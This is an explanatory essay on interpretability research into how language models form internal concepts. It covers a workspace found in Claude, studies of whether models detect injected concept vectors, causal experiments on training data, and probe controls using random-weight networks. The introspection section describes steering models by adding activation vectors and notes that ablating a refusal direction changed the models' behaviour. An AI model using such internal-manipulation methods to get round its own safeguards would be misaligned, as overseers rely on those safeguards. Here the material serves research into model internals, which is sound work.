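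Transformers also differ from the brain in mechanism and capacity. The brain keeps a thought active through loops of signals, whereas a transformer passes activity forward through its layers once for each token. People can hold three or four items in working memory. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, though many are related, and only about six remain when Claude reads a list of unrelated words. Convergence would predict this combination of similar function and different construction. Unfortunately, we would also expect it of a network that learned from the products of human thought and not from the brain's wiring itself.

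Swaps and deletions in a finished model cannot distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could look for the same organisation in a network trained on DNA sequences or on games between chess programs, where predicting well requires several steps but the data doesn't come from human thought. Finding it there would be much better evidence that the problem itself produces a workspace. Researchers could also train networks on text that varies in how much of it requires unspoken intermediate steps. If the workspace exists because it helps with such steps, it should be weaker in a network that rarely needed them.

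In the pretrained model, the workspace mostly holds what will help predict the coming text. After post-training, it also holds the assistant's own reactions. When Claude plays another character, "fictional" and "disclaimer" appear in the workspace at the start of each turn, and when it fails to suppress a thought as instructed, "damn" appears. Dehaene and Naccache distinguish the ability to make information available throughout the network, which the pretrained model already has, from self-monitoring, which seems to appear only after post-training. "Emerged on its own" therefore describes the general mechanism better than the self-monitoring, since developers use post-training to give the model a character with particular commitments.

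### Hoel's objection to the method

In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that there may be less of a workspace to explain than Anthropic thinks. The Jacobian lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model will say. Hoel argues that the model should therefore be expected to be able to report them, and that reasoning with them and applying them to new tasks come naturally with that ability. He describes the lens more plainly, as showing internal activity gradually turning into output. Anthropic's researchers grant that the logit lens, an older and cruder method that applies the model's output matrix directly to the middle layers, reveals much of the same structure. They also call their judgement about where the workspace ends "somewhat post-hoc".

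The objection is strong against the experiments on verbal report, where the lens finds nearly what it was built to find. It is weaker against the experiment with the Spanish passage. Directions chosen for their effect on speech in general might well have affected all speech, including the continuation of the passage, but they did not affect the continuation. Hoel does not discuss the individual experiments, and this one is hard to explain by reportability alone.

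Hoel's other criticism is about the layers. Anthropic's researchers checked whether words with similar directions at one layer also had similar directions at another. In Sonnet 4.5, the layers fell into three blocks, and the researchers identified the long middle one as the workspace. Hoel agrees that the method does not guarantee this result, because it calculates the directions separately at every layer. But when someone at the company Prime Intellect ran Anthropic's code on openly available models, sharp blocks did not appear. Hoel does not put much weight on this, as it was not an exact replication, and Anthropic's researchers had noted that the transitions are more gradual in some models.

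If the result holds up, it counts against the idea of a universal solution. Many of those models can reason in several steps without sharp blocks, so the blocks cannot be necessary for such reasoning, and something particular to Claude's design or training would have to explain them. The result would not invalidate the swap experiments, which don't depend on sharp boundaries between layers.

A commenter on Hoel's essay, who works in AI, rejects any comparison with the brain. The commenter still expects any network that has to chain steps efficiently to hold intermediate results in a small set of directions that many components reuse. The commenter therefore drops the word "workspace" but agrees that the structure arises because it is useful, so the dispute is mostly about what to call it and how closely it resembles anything in a brain.

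### Detecting an injected thought

An earlier Anthropic study of self-monitoring, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), tested whether a model can notice a change that researchers make inside it. In one test, Lindsey recorded the model's activity on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control prompt to get a vector for capital letters. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activity, and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it detected what seemed to be an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting.

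With the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never reported one. The model often reported the injection before writing anything that might reveal the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own answer.

Lindsey concedes that the training data include demonstrations of introspection, which a model could imitate to sound introspective. People often write about noticing an odd thought, for example. Such writing could supply the words, but it doesn't explain why the model uses them only when a vector is present. Some internal process must be responding to the vector, and the training data are unlikely to have described how to do that.

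The process remains unclear. Under Lindsey's definition, a model's report counts as introspection only if it is accurate, depends causally on the state it describes, and is not influenced by that state through the model's own written words. The model must also internally represent the state as a state, something like "I am having a thought about shouting", which Lindsey did not demonstrate directly.

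Injected vectors may push the model towards answering "yes", but that cannot fully explain why it reports them. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, tested a simple version of this explanation on Google's open model Gemma 3. If a vector worked by pushing the model along a single "yes" direction, the opposite vector should push it towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the result in both directions. In 23 per cent of pairs, the model reported an injection both times.

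The model may also detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity is internal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that models could not reliably distinguish tampering with their activity from tampering with their input, and concluded that the models probably have a general ability to detect anomalies. A network could acquire much of that ability without training on any text about minds, because detecting what doesn't fit the context helps predict almost any text.

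### The training stage behind the ability

Macar and colleagues found that pretraining alone was not enough for Gemma 3 to detect injected thoughts. The pretrained version reported an injected thought in about 40 per cent of trials with an injection and in 42 per cent of trials without one.

They then turned to OLMo 3.1, a model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes copies from each stage of training. The pretrained copy failed, and so did the next, which had been trained to imitate example replies. The first copy to succeed was the one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and adjusts the model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

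To find out what mattered about DPO, the researchers trained the imitation-trained copy further in several ways. They scored each resulting model by its rate of reporting real injections minus its rate of reporting injections that had not happened.

| Further training | Score (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Preference pairs, standard DPO | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, another method that contrasts the two replies | +14.3 |
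| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
| Preferred replies only, by imitation | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 |

Training on the contrast between preferred and rejected replies produced the ability, but training to imitate the preferred replies did not. The subject matter of the preference data made surprisingly little difference. When the researchers removed each category in turn, the score stayed between 8.3 and 14.2, so no single category was necessary. When they trained on one category alone, the score was between 3.8 and 14.9, so each was sufficient to some degree.

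This is better evidence about origin than anything available for Claude, because the researchers changed the training and measured what happened. It rules out a batch of examples about introspection in one part of the preference data as the source of the ability. But the ability still depends on the data, since reversing the pairs destroyed it. It could come from something that all the categories share. For example, preferred replies may generally avoid unfounded claims, which would teach the model to deny an injection unless it had some sign of one.

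The mechanism found in Gemma fits this suggestion. One group of features holds the model to a default answer of "no", and another group responds to the injected vector and suppresses the first. The pretrained model does not have this circuit. Ordinary prediction may still have taught the model to detect oddities, and preference training may only have connected them to a reliable answer. All these experiments began with a network already trained on a great deal of human writing, so we cannot tell from them whether the ability needs text about minds. Some people therefore propose training a model without any text on consciousness.

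Post-training can hide the ability as well as produce it. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. Lindsey had similarly found that some older Claude models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals.

An explanation in the prompt can also elicit the ability. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel et al., 2026) describes a version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, whose answers denied that a concept had been injected even though its middle layers carried clear signs of detecting it. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, the model's sensitivity rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false reports increased by only 0.6 percentage points. Its ability to tell nine injected concepts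 apart rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification would be about 3.2. Similar text in a training corpus might have a similar effect. If so, how often a model reports an injection could depend on training text about introspection, even though the underlying signal does not.

A year of such results has not settled whether any of this counts as introspection. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection, taking into account that models are trained to deny having mental states. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates for introspection are closed models such as Claude, and Shiller thinks researchers with access to those models now need to show that they are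 different.

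## The case that nobody can tell without a theory of learning, and the reply

To explain a concept by human writing, or by its usefulness for prediction, is partly to guess what training would have done in other circumstances. A sceptic may answer that nobody understands training well enough to make such guesses. In full, the argument is:

1. An origin claim says what training would have produced under other conditions, such as a different corpus.
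2. Only a complete theory of how networks learn could tell us what training would have produced under other conditions.
3. No complete theory of how networks learn exists.
4. Therefore nobody can assess the claim that a concept came from the data, or the claim that it did not.

The first premise holds for dependence claims and bias claims, but not for description claims, which we can check by reading the corpus, or for stage claims, which we can check by examining a copy of the network saved after pretraining. The third premise is true, at least for the kind of theory the sceptic has in mind. Most of the dispute is therefore about the second premise, particularly the word "complete". If a partial theory or an experiment can settle some origin claims, we can settle those without a complete theory.

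### What Yudkowsky has said

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, came close to this argument in a March 2023 essay for TIME that mostly called for a halt to training large AI systems. Yudkowsky agreed that the models of the day were "probably just imitating talk of self-awareness from their training data", but added that with so little insight into their internals, "we do not actually know". If GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, Yudkowsky expected that people could no longer justify saying "probably not self-aware" and could say only "I don't know; nobody knows."

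These remarks are about self-awareness, not concepts in general, and they don't go as far as the sceptic does. Yudkowsky thought one origin more probable than another, which makes sense only if some evidence bears on the question. The remarks also give a different reason for doubt than the sceptic's. Better insight into a network's internals would not by itself reveal how they arose, as the example of the copied weights showed. Tracing a model's talk of self-awareness to the corpus would not show that the model lacks self-awareness, just as children who learn the word "pain" from other people still feel pain.

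A year and a half later, Yudkowsky (2024) published an allegory, *The Owned Ones*, in which human explorers meet a species that keeps talking servants and trains them to deny having feelings. The humans ask whether anyone has raised a servant on books that never discuss consciousness and then asked it about its own existence. The owners object that this would be expensive and that some mentions of consciousness would probably slip through. The humans reply that they would be worried enough to run the experiment. Nobody in the story suggests that a theory of learning must come first, and recommending the experiment would be odd if only a theory could answer the question.

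### What theory can and cannot predict

At the level of arithmetic, we already have a complete theory of training. In the simplest form of gradient descent, each step replaces the weights w with

w − η∇L(w, batch),

where the batch is the text used at that step, ∇L records how the penalty changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. The starting weights and the sequence of batches then determine the finished network. But nobody can look at this rule and a corpus and say whether the network will form a pattern for deceit. In *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, which accompanies their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare this kind of knowledge to explaining a car's differential with quantum fields, when the person asking wants to hear about gears. The sceptic is asking for a theory of the gears, one that predicts concepts from a description of the corpus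 without carrying out every step.

Singular learning theory, founded by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, is one attempt. It considers an idealised learner that weighs up all possible settings of the weights in the light of n examples. Each region of settings, corresponding roughly to one kind of solution, has a cost of about

nL + λ log n,

where L is the solution's average penalty per example and λ measures how precisely the weights must be tuned to achieve it. The learner favours the region with the lowest cost. Suppose a crude solution has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.09 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the costs are about 1,092 and 1,361, so the crude solution wins. With 100,000, they are about 10,115 and 9,576, and the accurate one wins. The theory thus predicts that a learner may switch quite suddenly from one kind of solution to another as the data grow.

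In 2025 Baker and colleagues also used the theory to estimate how the parts of a transformer with three million weights would respond if its corpus contained slightly more computer code or legal text. This is close to a claim about origins, but it covers small shifts in the corpus rather than the removal of a whole subject. The mathematics describes the idealised learner, and gradient descent may behave differently. Someone must also already know what the candidate solutions are, because the formula doesn't identify any of them as a concept of deceit.

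Another programme from 2025, alternating gradient flows, deals with gradient descent itself, though only in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Kunin and colleagues showed that such a network learns one feature at a time. A neuron slowly aligns with the feature that would bring the greatest improvement, then grows quickly, and the process repeats with another neuron. They also worked out the order in which a simple network trained on modular addition learns its circles, which depends on how strongly each frequency appears in the code that represents the numbers. The theory therefore predicts how changing the code will change the order.

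For this small network, we can already use theory to work out what training would have produced under other conditions. We have no comparable theory for a large transformer trained on the web.

### Finding a cause without knowing how it works

Medical researchers have long established causes without a theory of how they act. In 1948 Britain's Medical Research Council reported a trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that randomly assigned patients to the drug plus bed rest or to bed rest alone. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients on streptomycin had died, compared with 14 of the 52 others. Biochemists only later worked out that the drug disrupts the way bacteria make proteins. The doctors could conclude that streptomycin saved lives without knowing this or having a complete theory of the human body.

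The same reasoning works for training. Suppose researchers prepare ten training runs with different random starting weights. They randomly assign five runs a corpus that includes documents about deceit and the other five a corpus without them, then score how well each trained network tracks deceit. If the documents made no difference, each network would have had the same score in either group. There are 252 ways to choose five networks from ten, and only one puts the five highest scores in the group with the documents, so the probability of that result by chance is 1 in 252, or about 0.4 per cent. This calculation depends on the random assignment and uses no theory of learning.

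The sceptic's second premise is therefore too strong. We can learn what training produces under other conditions by training under those conditions, which in effect applies the complete arithmetic theory without our having to understand its result in advance.

The experiment still needs a good control. Deleting documents makes the corpus shorter, and a network might do worse because it trained on less text. Researchers can replace the documents with the same amount of other text, much as both groups of tuberculosis patients in the streptomycin trial had bed rest. They can also check whether deleting an unrelated subject has the same effect. A difference between the networks would still not show which feature of the documents mattered, just as the trial did not show what the drug does to bacteria.

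Yudkowsky and Soares describe a smaller success of the same kind inside a finished network. Language models used to answer that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce examined a Llama model as it made this mistake, and found strong activity in parts of the network associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. A date or verse numbered 9.11 does come after one numbered 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer. They found a cause of the error and removed it without a general account of how the model works.

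The researchers changed only the model's activity, not its training, so they didn't show that it made the mistake because it was trained on the Bible. Training on dates alone might have produced the same error. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar distinction when they write that most interpretability research is about what an AI is thinking, and that it is harder to learn why it is thinking that.

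### Three levels of causal claim

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides causal questions into three levels. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to interpretability, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. The first level, association, concerns whether some internal activity predicts refusal. The second, intervention, concerns whether replacing that activity changes how often the model refuses. The third, the counterfactual, concerns whether a different activity would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that had tricked it into complying. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

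Their paper is about edits to finished models, but the levels apply just as well to training data. A survey of existing models might find that those with more discussion of deceit in their corpora have stronger patterns for deceit. This is an association. Larger networks usually train on larger corpora, which contain more of everything, so the size of the network might explain the stronger patterns. In Pearl's notation, the survey estimates

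P(concept | documents absent),

while an experiment estimates

P(concept | do(documents absent)),

where "do" means that researchers removed the documents themselves instead of looking for corpora that happened to lack them. The ten training runs belong to this second level.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that an intervention can show that something is sufficient for an effect without showing that it is necessary. In the preference data for OLMo 3.1, for instance, any one category of examples was enough to give the model some ability to detect injected thoughts, but none was necessary. Someone who had only tried adding one category might have wrongly concluded that it was necessary.

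The counterfactual question is whether a particular network would have lacked the concept if its corpus had lacked the documents. An average effect only partly answers it. Suppose 80 per cent of networks form a concept when the documents are present, and 40 per cent of other networks form it when they are absent. Imagine 100 random starts that match these rates, each with one fixed outcome with the documents and one without. At most 40 starts can lead to the concept in both cases, because only 40 lead to it without the documents. At least 20 must do so, because 80 and 40 add up to 20 more than 100. So of the 80 networks that form the concept with the documents, between 40 and 60 would have lacked it without them. If we know nothing else about one of these 80 networks, the probability that it needed the documents is between 50 and 75 per cent.

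With patients, that range is often the best one can do, because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. Researchers can, however, train a network twice from the same starting weights, keeping the remaining text in the same order and changing only the documents in question. They must decide what to replace those documents with, since a network might form the concept if the replacements were novels but not if they were recipes. Joshi and colleagues make the general point that a counterfactual has a definite answer only when one specifies what stays fixed. Rounding differences between computers can also make two otherwise identical runs diverge, so researchers may need to repeat the training both with and without the documents.

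In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad research. Their count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". The word "inherited" in Anthropic's account of emotion patterns could also be read as claiming more than the evidence allows.

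### What the sceptic is right about

Researchers can answer the sceptic best with experiments on small networks, because experiments on larger ones usually cost too much. But a result from a network with one billion weights may not hold for one with a trillion, just as a drug that works in mice may fail in people. With a good theory of learning, researchers could predict when such a result would hold.

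This worry has already shaped one attempt to carry out the experiment in Yudkowsky's allegory. *pretraining an llm without mentions of consciousness*, a proposal posted on LessWrong, estimates that the computing would cost roughly $3 million to $30 million, because it aims for a model with about a trillion weights. It cites Anima Labs, a group that studies the behaviour of language models, for the view that interesting introspective abilities need at least 70 billion weights. In the discussion, one commenter thought 30 billion might be enough, and another said the 70 billion figure came from one member of Anima Labs more than from the group as a whole. The version of OLMo 3.1 that learned to detect injected thoughts had 32 billion weights, so at least one ability that looks introspective appears below 70 billion.

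Without a theory, the natural approach is to repeat an experiment at several sizes and look for a trend. If removing some documents weakens a concept by about the same amount in networks of 100 million, one billion and ten billion weights, we can reasonably expect a similar effect at 30 billion, but less so at a trillion. The trend also wouldn't reveal an ability that appears only above a certain size. It is hard to guess even whether the trend would overestimate or underestimate the effect in a larger network. A larger network may need the documents less because it is better at working out a concept from indirect evidence, but it may also learn more from a few rare documents that would have little effect on a small network.

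The sceptic is also right to doubt precise claims about a single training run that nobody will repeat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had particular starting weights and was trained on its data in a particular order. Its developer could retrain it from the same start, but post-training complicates the comparison. When a model learns from ratings of its own replies, removing a document from pretraining changes the replies and therefore the ratings. The developer could allow those changes or keep the original ratings, but these are different counterfactuals. Repeated runs could still show how often a model of that design forms the concept without the document. If it almost never did, most people would reasonably accept that Sonnet 4.5 had needed the document, but if it did about half the time, we still wouldn't know whether Sonnet 4.5 had.

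Claims that no data could have mattered are the hardest to establish. A single corpus on which the concept fails to form would refute such a claim, but no number of successful runs can confirm it, because there is always another corpus to try. Confirming it would take a proof about the architecture and the training procedure, which current theory cannot supply for large models. Taken literally, the claim is also false, since a network with no training data has no concepts. Its defenders usually mean something narrower, perhaps that the concept would form on any large body of ordinary text that does not discuss it, and experiments can at least test that.

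### What outsiders cannot test

"Nobody knows" can mean that nobody could find out, that nobody has tried, or that the people who could find out work at a company and have not published. For most claims about Claude, the second or third meaning is closer to the truth. Anthropic can search Claude's training corpus, examine its checkpoints and pay for new training runs of it, while outsiders can do none of these things.

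A complete theory of learning would not remove this obstacle, because using it to predict a network's concepts would require knowing the corpus as well as the architecture and training procedure, and outsiders would still not know what was in Claude's corpus. Even without the theory, Anthropic could help settle a description claim without publishing the corpus, by reporting how many documents of some kind it had trained on or by letting an outside group run searches. Access to a few checkpoints would be enough to settle many stage claims. Only dependence and bias claims need new training.

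Some developers publish nearly everything. The non-profit group EleutherAI built Pythia, a family of models released in 2023, for studying how networks change during training. The OLMo family is closer to a modern assistant.

| | Claude | Gemma 3 | Pythia | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | private | public | public | public |
| Pretraining corpus | private | private | public | public |
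| Checkpoints from during pretraining | private | private | 154 for each model | public |
| Post-training data | private | private | no post-training | public |
| Largest model | undisclosed | 27 billion weights | 12 billion weights | 32 billion weights |

When a developer publishes only a model's weights, as Google does with Gemma, outsiders can run probes and steering experiments, but they cannot search the training corpus or trace how a concept developed during pretraining.

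Pythia is the better family for careful comparisons. Its original eight sizes, from 70 million weights upwards, were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes does not come from different data. In 2025 other researchers added nine new random starts for each of five small sizes, up to 410 million weights, so we can see how much a concept varies by chance. But Pythia's models are weak by current standards, and because they had no post-training, we can't use them to study how an assistant acquires its character. Pythia is also no longer as open as it was, because the main public host of its corpus took down a component made up of pirated books after a copyright complaint in 2023.

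OLMo 3 covers the later stages, including the examples and preferences that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, which is why Macar and colleagues could vary the preference data. Varying the pretraining data would cost far more. A common estimate is that training a transformer takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. By that estimate, the largest Pythia model, trained on about 300 billion tokens, took 2 × 10²² operations, and the largest OLMo 3 model, trained on between five and six trillion, took about 10²⁴, or some 50 times as many. Anyone may download the corpus and remove a subject from it, but few university groups could afford to retrain the largest model even once, and a fair comparison needs several runs.

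## What the finished network can show about its past

Someone who has only a model's finished weights must infer from them where its concepts came from. A very small example shows that this can be impossible, even when every weight is visible.

### Two histories with the same result

Suppose we train a model with a single weight, y = wx, on one pair of numbers, x = 1 and y = 2. The squared error is (w − 2)², which gradient descent minimizes by bringing w to 2. If we instead train the model on x = 2 and y = 4, the squared error is (2w − 4)², which equals 4(w − 2)², and w again ends at 2. The two finished models are identical, so no method of inspecting them could show which pair produced which.

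Stopping training early doesn't necessarily help. If w starts at 0 and the step size is 0.1, the first pair moves w to 0.4, then 0.72, then 0.976. The second pair produces the same sequence if the step size is 0.025. Someone who knew the step size could tell the pairs apart by the speed of learning, but the step size isn't recorded in w.

A large language model has billions of weights, and two different corpora would almost never give all of them the same values, so the weights must contain a great deal of information about the model's training. But concepts tend to be like w in the example. Both pairs of numbers follow the rule "double it", and w stores only that rule, not the pair it was learned from. Similarly, novels, newspapers and advice columns may all show what desperate people do, and a network that learned the common pattern might end up with much the same concept whichever of them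 it trained on.

### Memorised text

Some training data, such as a person's phone number, can't be inferred from the rest of the corpus, so a network can predict them reliably only by storing them. If a model correctly completes a long, arbitrary string, the best explanation is that its training data contained that string.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) invented people, gave each one six attributes such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite board game, and fine-tuned language models on their biographies. The fine-tuned models learned the attributes, while a model without this training could not predict them. The study had a different purpose, but it provides a clear example of how a model's knowledge can reveal its training data. If each attribute had ten equally likely values, the chance of guessing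 all six for one person would be one in a million. A model that gets them right has almost certainly trained on the biography or on something derived from it.

Extracting a passage from a network is evidence that the passage was in its training data, but doesn't show that the network learned a particular concept from it. A model that can recite Lady Macbeth's speeches may have learned its concept of guilt from other text. The speeches may also have entered the training data through essays that quote them, so recitation doesn't always identify the source document. Failure to extract a passage is only weak evidence that the network never trained on it, because a network can learn from a passage without being able to repeat it.

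### Checking that the concept is in the network

Probing and steering can show that a concept is present and in use, but not where it came from, as the example of the copied weights showed. They also can't show when it formed, because the results would be the same whether that happened in the first hour of training or the last. Comparing the network with its base model, as Anthropic did for its emotion vectors, can narrow down the stage of training when the concept formed, but this requires weights from earlier in training.

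Before asking where a concept came from, researchers also need to rule out that the probe learned it by itself. The standard check comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo, a language model of the time. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by recognising each word and memorising its label.

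| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more flexible probe was hardly any better at grammar but far better at memorising. Its score of 97.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech, and the linear probe's result is somewhat stronger evidence.

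Barez and colleagues still present this check as a baseline in 2026, but its weakness is the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. A network's activity normally identifies the current word, so it already contains what is needed to look up any label attached to that word. The paper's method, which reads a model's knowledge through prompts instead of an added classifier, got 74 per cent on random labels. By Hewitt and Liang's measure it was the least selective method tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

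A control also has to account for any shortcut that a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would produce the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had picked up more than position.

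### Probing networks with random weights

A probe can pass all these checks on information that the network never learned. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo that kept its trained word vectors but had untrained layers above them. A linear probe on this version reached 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 for the two trained layers. Most of what the probe needed was already in the vectors for individual words.

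*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had run so many statistical tests that some were bound to give positive results by chance. To check for similar false positives in a neural network, researchers can run the same analysis on copies with random weights. With 100 such copies, the trained network's result is significant at about the 1 per cent level only if it beats all of them.

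The paper applied this test to BERT, an older Google language model, using probes to predict whether a film review was favourable. The probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

It may seem strange that one can read praise from a network that has learned nothing. Suppose a random network represents "great" by a random vector g and "awful" by a random vector a, both of length 1. With hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly always close to right angles, so g·a is about 0. The direction g − a then separates the words:

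(g − a)·g ≈ 1
(g − a)·a ≈ −1.

A probe trained on labelled reviews can find this direction, but the knowledge that "great" is praise comes from the people who labelled them. The network provides only a distinct vector for each word.

The meaning of a random baseline depends on which weights are random. Another of the paper's tests probed a small Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places. Before the first layer, the probe accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in coordinates. This comparison kept Pythia's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers after them, so the figure shows that much of the geography was in the trained word vectors, not that an untrained network knows geography. Passing the vectors through random layers reduced the figure to about 38 per cent, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained model was clearly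 ahead of the random ones, so training the layers had added something too.

### Sparse autoencoders on networks with random weights

A sparse autoencoder uses no labels, so nobody can introduce a concept through them. But it also finds apparently meaningful patterns in random networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 patterns from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge which highlighted words in sample passages had actually activated the pattern.

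In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the same word no longer had a consistent representation.

One explanation is that random layers preserve structure in the text. Suppose the activity entering a layer is Dz, where z is a long list that is mostly zeros and each column of D is the direction for one word or property. If the layer multiplies this by a random matrix W, the result is

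W(Dz) = (WD)z.

The directions have changed from the columns of D to those of WD, but the same few entries of z are active, so an autoencoder can still separate them. Real layers also contain steps other than multiplication by a matrix. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may even make activity sparser, but they left open how much each effect contributes.

The patterns themselves differed between the trained and random networks. One from an untrained network responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant shoes or medical training devices. Another, from a network with random layers, responded to "small". A pattern from the trained network responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each pattern's activity spread across different tokens. The spread grew in later layers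 of the trained models but mostly stayed low in the random ones.

A pattern that tracks one word is therefore poor evidence of learning, and one that connects different words with a common meaning is much better. Anthropic's "afraid" vector responds to a rising dose of Tylenol, which is good evidence of learning by this standard. We wouldn't expect random layers to connect a large number of milligrams with stories about frightened people.

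Other experiments give reason for caution about sparse autoencoders even when the network is fully trained. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept parts of autoencoders at or near their random starting values and applied them to trained Gemma and Llama models. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for making targeted changes to the model's answers, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal ones. In a simulation with 3,200 known true directions, three of four leading designs reconstructed 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions. They found the most common directions but missed nearly all the rare ones. A list of patterns from a sparse autoencoder is therefore an unreliable inventory of what a network has learned, especially for concepts that are rare in its training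 text.

### Faces in untrained vision networks

The best-known case of a concept that seems to precede training comes from vision research. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021), Baek, Song and colleagues gave random weights to AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and showed it faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. Of the 43,264 units in the last layer they examined, about 250 on average responded significantly more to faces than to the other images. At their threshold, chance alone would produce about 43 at most. The units responded less to scrambled faces, so they were not simply detecting eyes or skin texture. A simple classifier using only these units told faces from other objects almost as well as one using the whole layer.

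The researchers also tested 1,000 classes of object other than faces and found selective units for 39 of them, including a flower called the gazania. Selective units tended to be more common for classes whose images were easy to separate from the rest, often those with a simple overall shape. The architecture may therefore favour simple shapes, including faces, without containing anything specific to faces.

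Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) later disputed even this in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*. They looked for units selective for faces, bodies and scenes in 20 untrained networks of four designs, using a much stricter threshold and checking the units on a separate set of images. No untrained network passed, while trained networks reliably did. Some units appeared at a looser threshold, but their preferences did not consistently hold for new images. Baek and colleagues had also tried new faces and found that the preference held, so the disagreement is not only about the threshold. The later study covers more designs and is more convincing about strong selectivity, but a weak preference could still exist before training.

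Baek and colleagues also trained their networks. When they trained a network on images from which they had removed recognisable faces, its remaining face units were less selective than those in the untrained network. When they used images with extra faces, the face units became more selective, although there were fewer of them. The training data therefore determined whether the preference supplied by the random weights grew stronger or weaker.

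### What random networks reveal about inductive bias

If a method finds a pattern in a network with random weights, finding it with the same method in a trained network is no evidence that the network learned it. Researchers can still measure how much stronger or more general the pattern is after training, and only that increase needs to be explained by learning.

But a pattern counts as an internal concept here only if changing it changes behaviour in a way that fits the idea, and the pattern in the random network does not yet meet that condition. A language model with random weights produces gibberish, and steering it towards "fear" would change the text without making it fearful. Finding similar patterns before and after training also doesn't show that one grew out of the other, because training might have destroyed the original and built a new one. Establishing continuity requires copies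 of the network saved during training.

Beyond the network's starting point, inductive bias also includes what gradient descent tends to learn, which cannot be seen in the random initial weights. The small network that learned modular addition had no rotation algorithm at the start, yet weight decay favoured that algorithm over a memorised table. So training can favour an algorithm that is absent from the untrained network.

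### Several explanations for one network

Even a complete account of how a network works now may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to examine every possible circuit, meaning a part of the network that might perform the computation. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.

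They also tested two algorithms that compute the same function:

(A or B) and not (A and B)
(A and not B) or (B and not A).

The first algorithm checks that at least one input is true, then rules out the case where both are true. The second checks separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true. To test an algorithm, the researchers matched its intermediate steps to groups of neurons, changed the activity of those neurons, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to the neurons.

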